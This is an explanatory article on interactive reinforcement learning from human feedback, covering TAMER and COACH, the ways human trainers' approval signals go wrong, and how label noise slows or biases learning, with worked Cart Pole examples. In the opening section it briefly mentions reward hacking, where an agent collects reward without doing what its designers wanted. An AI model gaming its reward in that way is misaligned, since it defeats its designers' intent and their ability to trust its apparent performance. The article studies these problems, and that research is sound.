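# Noisy human feedback in interactive reinforcement learning and the classifiers that correct it

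## What is interactive reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person watches a software agent or robot attempt a task and signals, while it is still learning, whether it is doing well. The agent changes its behaviour to get more approval. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took the idea from animal training. The trainer presses a button or says "yes" or "no", and software turns the signal into a number, usually +1 for approval and -1 for disapproval. This signal is usually called evaluative feedback.

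Trainers make mistakes, and a basic learner has no way of noticing them. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, attribute these mistakes to limited expertise, mental load and distraction, among other causes. They put a classifier between the trainer and the agent. The classifier first learns what correct feedback looks like from a small set of trusted labels. During the agent's training, it picks out feedback that is probably wrong, and the system drops or reverses it. How well this works depends on what the agent does with a label and what kind of mistake the trainer makes, so we need terms for both.

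### One task and its vocabulary

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* is a standard small test problem. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. At every step the agent receives the *state*, s, which consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action*, a, is a push of fixed force to the left or right. An episode (one attempt) ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

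The agent's *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A sensible policy might push right with probability 0.9 when the pole is tipping to the right.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives a *reward* after each action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return. In Cart Pole, the reward is +1 for every step, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps the episode lasted.

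That reward is easy to write down but gives the agent very little information about any single push. A push that will make the pole fall gets the same +1 as one that keeps it up, and the agent can only tell them apart by how long its episodes last. Knox and Stone point out that an attentive trainer removes much of this difficulty because she can predict a push's effects and judge it within moments of seeing it.

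A human trainer can also help when the reward function is hard to write, and for many tasks it is much harder to write than it is for Cart Pole. Li and colleagues note that even carefully designed rewards contain errors, which can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. Demonstrating the task is sometimes no easier than writing a reward function. For example, few people can fly a helicopter, but many could tell a steady hover from a bad one.

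In the pure form of this setting, the agent never receives the environment's reward. Experimenters use it only to evaluate the policy.

Researchers have had some success feeding the trainer's +1s and -1s into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm as if they were rewards. However, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that this often produces "positive reward cycles". If some loop of behaviour collects more praise than scolding, an agent that maximises total praise will repeat the loop and never finish the task. TAMER and COACH, the two algorithms that matter most for what follows, each interpret the feedback differently.

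### TAMER: predict the trainer

Knox and Stone's algorithm TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") treats the trainer's feedback as coming from a function H(s, a) that scores every action in every state. It fits a model Ĥ to that function from the signals received so far, and the agent takes the available action with the highest Ĥ. The agent does not add up future approval, because the trainer is assumed to have already taken the consequences into account.

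Suppose that in some state Ĥ is 0.4 for pushing left and 0.1 for pushing right. The agent pushes left and the trainer gives -1, so the prediction error is -1 - 0.4 = -1.4. With a step size of 0.5 and a model that keeps a separate value for each state and action, the value for left drops to -0.3. The next time the agent reaches this state, it pushes right. TAMER explores by switching actions in this way, which Knox and Stone found sufficient in both of their test tasks. When the trainer gives no signal, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may just have stopped watching.

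*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network, so that the state could be a raw video-game image. Because trainers press the button late, it spreads each signal h over whatever the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. It then minimises the weighted squared error w·(Ĥ(s, a) - h)², where w is the assumed probability that the trainer meant that moment. After fifteen minutes of human feedback on the Atari game Bowling, the agents often outscored their trainers.

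### COACH: treat the signal as an advantage

COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") comes from the 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues, and it needs one more definition. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards, and V(s) for the expected return if it simply follows the policy from the start. The *advantage* is the difference:

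A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent does on average in that state. Suppose a right push leads to 80 more steps of balance, a left push leads to 40, and the agent picks each half the time. The average, V, is then 60, and the advantages are +20 and -20. If the agent improves until it pushes right 90% of the time, and the 80 and 40 stay fixed, V rises to 76 and the advantage of pushing right shrinks to +4. A trainer whose feedback tracks the advantage therefore praises a good action less as the agent learns to choose it more often. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people do roughly this.

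In a standard actor-critic algorithm, a second learned model (the critic) estimates the advantage and the policy moves accordingly. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's signal f in its place. Deep COACH, from Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, does the same with a neural-network policy whose adjustable parameters are θ. The core of the update is

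∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · f ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and E is the average over the actions the policy takes. The gradient of log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying by f = +1 moves the policy in that direction, and f = -1 moves it the opposite way.

As a numerical example of one step, suppose the policy has a single parameter θ for one Cart Pole state and pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(-θ)). At θ = 0, the agent is equally likely to push left or right. Suppose it pushes right and the learning rate is 1. The gradient of log π(right|s) with respect to θ is 1 - π(right|s), which is 0.5.

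- If f = +1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of pushing right goes from 0.50 to 0.62.
- If f = -1, θ falls to -0.5 and the probability of pushing right goes from 0.50 to 0.38.

If the agent had already been pushing right 90% of the time, the gradient would have been 0.1, and the same praise would have raised the probability only to about 0.91.

Two mechanisms make this usable with real people, who respond late and seldom. An *eligibility trace* is a running sum of recent gradients, with older terms shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The agent multiplies the feedback by the whole sum, so a single press reinforces or discourages several recent actions. A *replay buffer* stores past experience that the agent repeatedly samples for training, so one label, right or wrong, can be used in many updates. COACH also shifts each signal back by a fixed number of steps to allow for reaction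 time, which MacGlashan and colleagues put at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a press would arrive roughly 6 to 24 decisions late.

Arumugam and colleagues used these parts to train agents on tasks in the video game Minecraft, from raw pixels, in 10 to 15 minutes of interaction. They also used image-processing layers that had already learned to compress the game's images.

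In theory, COACH treats feedback as an advantage, which has a size and shrinks as the agent improves, but experimenters often use a fixed +1 or -1 instead. Li and colleagues use a *scripted trainer*, a program that stands in for the person. It gives +1 when the agent chooses the same action as an already trained expert policy and -1 when it does not, until it has used up the *feedback budget*, the largest number of signals the agent may receive. This is closer to policy feedback, a signal for whether the action matched a target policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally under both policy feedback and true advantage feedback, because its updates leave out the discount factor. A variant that restores the factor provably converges under both. So for ±1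 labels, the Deep COACH update is probably best seen as a rule that tends to work, without the guarantee that the word "convergent" in its name suggests.

### Other things a trainer can say

Approval and disapproval are only one kind of human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Two are enough here: whether the person is evaluating or instructing, and whether the judgement concerns one piece of behaviour or compares several.

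To give a *preference label*, the trainer watches two short recordings of the cart and says which is better. The agent uses these labels to fit a reward function that tends to score the preferred recordings higher, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the fitted rewards. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, report that people may need to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions this way. But the agent needs more practice. Warnell and colleagues report that the best-known preference method takes around 10 million simulated steps, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER.

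*Action advice* names the action to take, such as "push right now". A *correction* is similar, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it as an improved version of something the agent has just done. The person may specify a better action or physically push a robot into the right position. In an *intervention*, the trainer stops the agent, for instance by catching the pole before it drops. These categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Saunders and others in which people blocked catastrophic actions and the learner treated each block as evaluative feedback.

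Cart Pole hides one difference between these channels because it has only two actions, so a -1 for pushing left amounts to advice to push right. With ten actions, a -1 rules out one and leaves nine. But there are only two possible labels regardless of the number of actions, so a system that detects a wrong label can correct it by switching to the other one.

### What counts as a wrong label

Suppose that each state-action pair has one correct label, f. The trainer's label is wrong when it differs from f, and the *noise rate*, p, is the share of labels that are wrong. For comparison, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets in supervised learning.

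When the trainer is scripted, an expert policy supplies the correct labels, and the experimenter deliberately flips some of them. When the trainer is a person, it is less certain that each state and action has a single correct label. A trainer might praise a beginner's clumsy push and scold the same push a few minutes later, and under COACH's interpretation of feedback, both labels may be correct.

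Noise rates say how many labels are wrong. They don't say which ones, and there the literature distinguishes three cases.

**Symmetric noise** flips every label with the same probability p, whatever the state, the action or the correct answer. In Cart Pole, for example, a noise rate of 30% means the trainer's button randomly sends the wrong signal three times in ten. A trainer who answers correctly on half the presses and guesses on the rest has a noise rate of 25%, because random guesses are right half the time. A trainer with a 40% rate would be guessing on four presses out of five. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

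**Asymmetric noise** depends on the correct label. In image classification, this usually means that one class gets mistaken for a particular other class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of trucks labelled as automobiles in blurry pictures. With only two labels, each can only be mistaken for the other, so noise is asymmetric when the two flip rates differ. For example, a lenient Cart Pole trainer approves 40% of bad pushes but never scolds a good one. This trainer's overall noise rate falls as the agent improves, from 20% when half of the pushes are bad to 4% when one in ten is, even though the trainer's behaviour hasn't changed.

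**Feature-dependent noise** depends on what the trainer is looking at. For preference labels, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) define it in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* as a flip probability that varies with the features of the two recordings. The probability can rise, for example, when the recordings look alike. Uniform noise is the special case where it is constant. For evaluative feedback, the equivalent is a noise rate p(s, a) that varies with the state and the action. Researchers working on image labels call this instance-dependent noise, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes it as a better model of real annotation errors than noise that ignores the input.

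In Cart Pole, a trainer might judge every push correctly when the pole is clearly tipping but guess when it is nearly upright, because either push looks fine. If the pole is nearly upright 60% of the time, the overall noise rate is 30%, the same as for the faulty button. But the button's errors are spread over every state, while this trainer's errors all occur when the pole is nearly upright, where half the labels are wrong.

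## How do human trainers' signals go wrong?

Suppose a Cart Pole trainer presses "disapprove" right after a good push. She may have hit the wrong key, or she may have been reacting to the previous push. She may have misread the pole and thought the push was bad. Or she may have meant something the algorithm cannot represent, such as "fine, but you should be doing better by now". The agent receives -1 in every case, and papers on noisy feedback usually call all of these cases noise.

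Whether reversing a trainer's signal helps depends on why the trainer gave it. Reversing a slip recovers what the trainer meant, and reversing a misjudgement gives the agent a better label than the trainer did. But if the trainer gave a -1 deliberately and for a reason, reversing it destroys information.

### Slips: the wrong key, or the right key too late

Slips are easiest to count in a task where there is almost nothing to misjudge. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) used an online game that comes close to this. A cartoon dog stands in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 points around the edge. The dog runs towards one of the four sides, and the trainer can reward it, punish it or do nothing.

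From the signals people gave, Loftin and colleagues estimated an error rate of 8.5% for volunteers and 3.4% in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Most of these errors were probably slips, because it is easy to tell whether a dog ran towards a rat. One participant "kept getting mixed up at first and hitting the wrong buttons", and another complained about their own timing.

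Bad timing can do far more damage than this. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb the right-hand hill. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The experimenters explained this to all 20 participants, university students with no background in machine learning. Ten judged the agent's last action with a yes or no, and the other ten told it to go left or right next. Each step lasted half a second unless the participant changed the speed.

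The advice was almost twice as accurate as the evaluations. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the evaluators cannot have been right much more than half the time, even though they knew the solution. Pressing keys at random would have made them right about half the time.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that late key presses explain most of the gap. If "go left" arrives one step late, it is probably still good advice, because the car needs to accelerate the same way for many steps in a row. But a late "no" is applied to whatever the agent has just done. An untrained agent choosing at random among its three actions (left, right or no push) repeats its previous action only one time in three, so the "no" usually applies to a different action from the one the trainer meant to reject.

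The advisers' errors are consistent with this explanation, since they clustered in the middle of the valley, where the right action changes. But the experiment didn't vary the delay, and judging a particular action may also be harder than following a rule such as "keep going the way you're going". The data are also limited, since participants intervened on about nine steps each on average, and evaluators intervened on fewer than half as many steps as advisers.

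A slower robot gives people time to respond. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024), people trained a robot arm to trap a small stationary robot under a cup. Most of the arm's actions took 1.2 seconds, so most feedback arrived before the action was over. Everyone still took some time to respond, though 7 of the 22 participants estimated their own delay at a hundredth of a second or less, which is faster than anyone can react.

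The evidence on inattention and fatigue is less clear. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which some people who faced a stream of questions from a learning agent said they would "turn their brain off". But in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected feedback to tail off as their 18 participants got used to the job, and found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping.

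### Misjudgements: people who mean what they press and are mistaken

One sign that people's judgements are unreliable is that they rate the same behaviour differently when they see it again. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were the same as the first hundred, but the participants weren't told this. Half of them rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

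The group that labeled clips as good or bad gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3% of cases, on a task that Yu and colleagues chose because it is among the easiest to understand. If each label is flipped independently with probability p, two labels for the same clip agree with probability (1 - p)² + p², so 76.3% agreement implies p ≈ 14%.

A rater's consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy. Making the same mistake twice counts as consistent, which would make the true error rate higher. A rater who deliberately became stricter halfway through counts as inconsistent but may not have made a mistake.

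People who gave scores repeated them exactly only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points 77.7% of the time. Random clicking would produce about 9% and 40%, while with two buttons it would produce exact repeats 50% of the time. The scores also correlated about as well as the binary labels with the quantities that TAMER and COACH try to estimate. The common belief that a finer scale just adds noise therefore looks too simple, at least if the learner doesn't treat a 7 and an 8 as very different.

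Some misjudgements consistently lean one way. In psychology, a *contrast effect* is a shift in judgement away from whatever the person saw just before, so that a decent gymnast looks worse after a brilliant one. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday’s Reward is Today’s Punishment*, tested for this in six randomised trials with 900 Mechanical Turk workers, though the groups they ended up comparing had only 31 to 41 people each.

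Participants watched an agent play a whole game of Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout and rated it from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). They then rated a second video, in which the agent was of middling skill. The experimenters varied how good the first agent was:

- After watching a beginner, people rated the middling agent higher than the control group did, in all three games.
- After watching an expert, they rated it lower, again in all three games.
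- When the Pong score was visible, the overrating persisted, but the underrating was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069).
- When the second Pong video came from an agent 80% of the way through training, there was no significant effect. Ramesh and colleagues think it may have looked too much like the expert.

These ratings are for complete games, so applying them to a +1 or -1 for a single push is an extrapolation. It's plausible because an agent's performance varies a lot while it learns, and a trainer who has just watched a lucky streak may well mark down the ordinary play that follows.

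The same paper reports that contrast effects cut an agent's performance by up to 98% in simulations where a scripted trainer, rather than a person, shrank the game's own reward as the agent's best score rose. In Beam Rider, the agent did better under some of these schedules than with the unmodified reward. I therefore consider the human result fairly solid but the size of the harm unsettled.

Trainers' limited expertise is hard to measure in these studies because the experimenters mostly explained the task first. Researchers who want to simulate a novice have to choose an error rate. Huang and colleagues surveyed 18 robot-learning papers and found one that used 32.7%. They also found cases where people struggled because the robot's movements were too subtle to see. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained with COACH acted on processed camera images that its trainer never saw, so she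 had to judge its actions without being able to tell what it was reacting to.

Asking trainers how reliable they are doesn't seem to help much. In the cup-catching study, 8 of the 22 participants rated their own accuracy at 99% or higher. Self-reported and measured accuracy had a correlation of 0.33. This was not statistically significant, although a sample of 22 could easily miss a moderate relationship. Participants judged their own generosity better, with a correlation of 0.63.

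### Signals that are right but mean something else

#### Silence

A trainer who says nothing may be bored, satisfied, or withholding praise on purpose, as many dog trainers do. Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by how often people responded to right and wrong actions. A "reward-focused" trainer responds to more than half of the right actions and fewer than half of the wrong ones, and a "balanced" trainer responds to more than half of both.

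Of 227 sessions with volunteers, 125 were reward-focused, 93 were balanced, and only 6 were punishment-focused. In the other 3, the trainer rarely responded to anything. Some volunteers came from dog-training communities, which probably inflated the reward-focused share. On Mechanical Turk, 85% of the sessions with the dog were balanced and 14% were reward-focused. What silence means therefore depends on the trainer, and it can change partway through a session. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions shifted from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because trainers began to single out mistakes once the dog was mostly right.

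To see how much silence can tell the agent, take a trainer who misreads 8.5% of actions, stays silent after 10% of those she thinks are right, and stays silent after 90% of those she thinks are wrong. Under Loftin and colleagues' model, the probability of silence is:

- after a right action: 0.915 × 0.1 + 0.085 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17
- after a wrong action: 0.085 × 0.1 + 0.915 × 0.9 ≈ 0.83

Trainers are about five times as likely to give no feedback after a wrong action as after a correct one. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from this silence, while some other algorithms try to infer what it means.

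A trainer's silence can also lower measured accuracy. Huang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all actions that received correct feedback, so a trainer who responds to only half of the actions scores 50% even if all of that feedback is correct.

#### Praise

People tend to give more praise than criticism. In Thomaz and colleagues' study, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and Bignold and colleagues' evaluators approved 66% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence of bias, because the agent may have deserved that much approval. But most of Thomaz and colleagues' participants gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the agent had learned the task. When Huang and colleagues compared each participant's share of positive feedback with the share of actions that were optimal, 90% of participants leaned slightly positive.

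Some of this may be encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people give up on criticism because the agent doesn't visibly react to it. When something goes wrong, people may also want to tell the agent what to do instead of just saying "bad". In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues let people choose between rating a salad-making robot and telling it what to do. They tended to rate it when it succeeded and instruct it when it made a mistake. A trainer with only two buttons can't give instructions.

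Lenient feedback can also be mistaken for error. In the cup-catching task, the arm might need to move both left and forward, in either order. A scripted trainer that compares each action with one expert's choice may mark one of these moves as wrong. Most human participants were more lenient and approved some actions that ranked below the best.

#### Guidance about what to do next

The participants in Thomaz and colleagues' study taught a game character called Sophie to bake a cake. They could send her positive or negative messages, which the instructions described as feedback, and could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. Yet 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf in front of her. No correct step of the recipe would have earned praise at that point, so they were most likely telling her to pick it up.

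The learning algorithm could not detect this, so it credited the reward to what Sophie had just done, which might have been putting down the eggs in the wrong place. The clickable objects probably encouraged people to point at things, so rewards meant for the next action could be less common with a plain yes/no button. They would also be much harder to detect there, since a +1 for the next action looks exactly like a +1 for the last one.

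#### Praise for improvement

The evidence for COACH's view of feedback comes from an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to cross a grid without walking on certain cells. MacGlashan and colleagues scripted the dog's behaviour, which for the first two rounds was "bad" (walking through the forbidden cells), "alright" (avoiding them but taking a detour) or "good" (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, and the experimenters compared the feedback on its first step, given on a scale from -50 to 50.

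| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

When dogs took the same step in the same place, people whose dog had behaved badly earlier praised it, and the others criticized it. An algorithm that assumes one correct label for each state and action has to treat one group's feedback as wrong.

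The result only partly fits COACH's advantage interpretation. A dog that stayed "alright" was doing exactly as well as its current policy, so its step had zero advantage. But it got the lowest average score of the three, though not significantly lower than the "good" group's. Perhaps people expect the agent to have improved by now and judge it against that higher standard.

This looks a lot like the contrast effect. In both experiments, people gave harsher feedback after seeing something better, but Ramesh and colleagues call this a bias and MacGlashan and colleagues call it a useful teaching strategy. They probably differ because the participants had different goals. It is a mistake to let the previous video change your answer when you are asked to rate a game from "terrible" to "excellent", but someone training a dog may be using the signal to mean "better" or "worse" than before. A log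 of +1s and -1s doesn't record whether the trainer was rating the behavior on its own or comparing it with what came before.

### When people contradict the reward function

Preference labels raise the same problem more sharply. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on human preference labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to manipulate a pen. According to a second-hand account, 60% of the human labels in one Adroit dataset and 55% in another contradict the task's reward function. These figures need to be checked against the paper's appendix before anyone relies on them.

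An error rate above 50% would mean that, by the reward's standard, the labels were worse than coin tosses and a learner would do better to reverse every one. In a small dataset, chance could produce such a rate. Among 100 labels, 55 that contradict the reward would be well within the range of pure guessing, and 60 would be near its edge. With many more labels, the same rates would need a systematic cause.

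People may have disagreed with the reward function because they were judging something else. A reward function typically adds up a score at every step, while a person watching a short clip may care more about whether the hand looks in control of the pen, or how the clip ends. Their labels are wrong if the reward function defines the task, but if the designers asked for human judgement because they didn't trust the reward function, the labels that disagree with it may be the most useful ones they have.

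The trained agents' scores don't establish whether the labels were mostly backwards. On the two Adroit datasets, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0, and a rival method scored 76.3 and 75.1, measured by the task's own reward. These scores would be surprising if the labels were mostly backwards, but the agents learned from fixed recordings, and such agents can sometimes do well with wrong rewards just by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the "survival instinct", and Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on other tasks partly to avoid it.

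A more direct test would show the disputed pairs to several new people. If they mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the reward, that would suggest a different view of the task. If they split evenly, the original labels were probably guesses.

### Do these errors look like symmetric noise?

Some errors, such as accidentally pressing the wrong key, probably don't depend on which label was correct, and the low error rates in the dog-and-rat game are consistent with that. Bignold and colleagues' evaluators also made errors throughout Mountain Car, with no obvious pattern. Their accuracy varied a lot from state to state, but some of that variation could be chance because there were so few labels.

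The results from Yu and colleagues' repeated clips are harder to reconcile with a constant flip rate. For 33 of the 45 people in the two-button group, the share of "good" labels changed by more than five percentage points between the first hundred clips and the second hundred. Independent flips at the 14% rate estimated above would produce a shift that large for only about three people in ten. A single noise rate for all trainers also hides differences between them. On average, each rater's pattern of labels differed significantly from those of 58% of the others.

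Contrast effects and praise for improvement violate the assumption in a different way, because the label depends on what the trainer saw earlier. Even the feature-dependent rate p(s, a) can't capture this, since the chance that the same action in the same state is marked "wrong" can change over time.

A trainer who misreads right and wrong actions equally often can still give very uneven labels if she stays silent after some of them. The reward-focused trainer described earlier misreads 8.5% of actions, whether they are right or wrong. Her label is wrong only about 1% of the time when she responds to a right action, but about 46% of the time when she responds to a wrong one, because she stays silent after most of the bad actions she recognises and praises most of the ones she misses. Almost half of the labels on the agent's bad moves therefore tell it to repeat them. Early in training, the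 agent can trust nearly every -1 only if it makes few good moves.

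## Why does wrong feedback harm the learned policy?

A single wrong label does limited damage because a later correct one can undo it. Over many labels, errors that cancel out add *variance*, which makes learning slow and jittery, while errors consistently in one direction add *bias*, which leads the agent to the wrong behaviour. More feedback reduces variance but not bias.

### Random errors weaken the update

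Under symmetric noise, the agent receives the correct label f with probability 1 - p and its opposite, -f, with probability p, so the average label is

(1 - p)·f + p·(-f) = (1 - 2p)·f

COACH multiplies the feedback label by the gradient of log π(a|s). Since labels are flipped with the same probability p in every state and for every action, the average update is (1 - 2p) times what it would be with correct labels. It keeps the same direction when p is below 0.5, is zero at 0.5, and reverses above 0.5.

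In the one-parameter Cart Pole example, a +1 for pushing right moved θ from 0 to 0.5. If +1 is the correct feedback and the noise rate is 40%, θ moves to 0.5 six times in ten and to -0.5 four times in ten. The average move falls to 0.1, but each move still has a size of 0.5.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the same factor for language models that learn to write code. The model writes several programs for each problem, and automatic tests score them. With probability p, the experimenters reversed all the scores for a problem. At noise rates up to 20%, the model scored within about one percentage point of a model trained on correct scores, and at 30% it lost about two points. At 40% it did much worse. The smaller losses are within the uncertainty, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points.

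### What noise costs in labels

Flipping each label with probability p multiplies the useful signal in the update by 1 - 2p but doesn't change the size of individual updates. Averaging over n labels reduces the random scatter by a factor of √n, so the agent needs roughly 1/(1 - 2p)² times as many labels to get the same ratio of signal to scatter.

| Noise rate | Average label when +1 is correct | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth | Chance that a majority of five is right |
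|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 640 | 99% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 360 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 160 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 40 | 68% |

For the last column, suppose five trainers independently label the same push and the agent believes the majority. At a noise rate of 40%, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

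At a noise rate of 40%, one label is right 60% of the time, and five labels are only slightly better. Reaching 95% accuracy would take about 65 labels, compared with 15 at a noise rate of 30%. At 65 labels per state-action pair, a budget of 1,000 labels would settle only about 15 pairs. A neural network can do better, because a label for one state also changes the network's behaviour in similar states.

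In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) ran simulations that allow a rough check of the 1/(1 - 2p)² rule. A scripted trainer gave feedback after every action as a simulated robot learned to sort objects or find its way through a maze. The learner was similar to COACH, but it added each +1 or -1 directly to the action's score instead of multiplying it by a gradient. For each noise rate, they ran 1,000 training sessions and recorded how many steps it took for 99% of the sessions to succeed.

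Sorting took 503 steps without noise, 892 at a noise rate of 10% and 4,065 at 30%. The maze took 393, 871 and 5,681 steps at the same rates. At 30%, the robot needed 8 times as many steps for sorting and 14 times as many for the maze as it did without noise, while the rule predicts about 6 times as many. The rule seems to underestimate the effect of noise, although noise may also affect the slowest sessions, which determine these figures, more than typical ones. At 50%, the robot failed to learn either task from feedback alone. Najar and colleagues tested nothing between 30% and 50%, so the experiment is consistent with a threshold at 50% but doesn't show exactly where it is.

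Noise also slows learning when the trainer rates whole episodes. In simulations for *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the policy converged more slowly as the share of random ratings rose.

### When errors bias the update

Asymmetric noise can add a bias. Suppose a trainer approves a share a of bad actions and disapproves of a share b of good ones. Her average label is 1 - 2b after a good action and 2a - 1 after a bad one, and one formula covers both:

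average label = (1 - a - b)·f + (a - b)

The factor 1 - a - b shrinks the true label, just as 1 - 2p did. The offset a - b is the same for good and bad actions and is positive if the trainer is lenient.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the same factor for language models. If it is above zero, noise slows learning but the model still ends up with correct answers. At zero the model makes no systematic progress, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments with a small model that wrote Python code showed the same switch from learning to unlearning. The finding that noise only slows learning when the factor is above zero assumes unlimited training and a model that already gets the answer right occasionally.

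#### When a lenient trainer does no harm

The offset cancels out if the agent samples its actions from its current policy. Suppose the agent pushes right with probability 0.9. The gradient of log π is then 0.1 for a right push and -0.9 for a left push. An offset c changes the average update by

c × (0.9 × 0.1 - 0.1 × 0.9) = 0

This works for any policy because the action probabilities add up to one, so praising every action equally cannot make them all more likely. The offset can vary from state to state, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state. Shah and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that the corrected version of COACH converges under advantage feedback.

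Deep COACH doesn't meet the condition. Arumugam and colleagues made it always take the most probable action, because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching at random. Suppose a very lenient trainer approves every good push and 60% of bad ones. Her average label is +1 for a good push and +0.2 for a bad one. An agent that sampled its actions would learn to prefer the good push. But if an agent that always takes its most probable action starts with the bad push, the average label of +0.2 makes that push even more probable. An early -1 might make the agent switch, but otherwise it never tries the good push and can't learn that it earns +1. The outcome therefore depends partly on luck.

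The reward-focused trainer from the previous section, who usually stays silent after mistakes, creates a similar trap. If silence counts as zero, her average signal is about +0.82 after a right action and -0.015 after a wrong one, so an agent stuck on the wrong action gets almost no negative feedback to make it switch.

Replaying old actions causes a different problem. Suppose the replay buffer contains equal numbers of left and right pushes from early in training, and right is correct. The very lenient trainer's labels pull the policy to the right with strength 1 and to the left with strength 0.2. If the agent keeps replaying these pushes without correction, it stops improving when it pushes right about 83% of the time (1 ÷ 1.2).

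To correct for this, Deep COACH multiplies each replayed update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. These *importance weights* would restore the cancellation if the agent had sampled its actions, but in Deep COACH it didn't. The update that Li and colleagues publish for their experiments omits the weights.

#### When most of the labels are wrong

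Under feature-dependent noise, the average label is (1 - 2p(s, a))·f, where f is the correct label and p(s, a) is the probability that the label is flipped. When more than half the labels for a state and action are wrong, the average update from that action moves the policy in the wrong direction.

This could easily happen in Cart Pole. When the cart has drifted to the right, bringing it back often starts with a short push further right. That push tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then move left underneath it. A trainer who doesn't know this sees the push toward the edge as a mistake. Suppose 70% of her labels for this push are wrong. A majority vote of five labels would then be right only 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 2%, so asking her for more feedback would make the agent more likely to learn the wrong answer.

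An overall noise rate hides such problems. The trainer who guesses whenever the pole is nearly upright has the same 30% noise rate as the faulty button. An agent can make up for the button's errors with about six times as many labels, but no amount of this trainer's feedback can teach it what to do when the pole is nearly upright.

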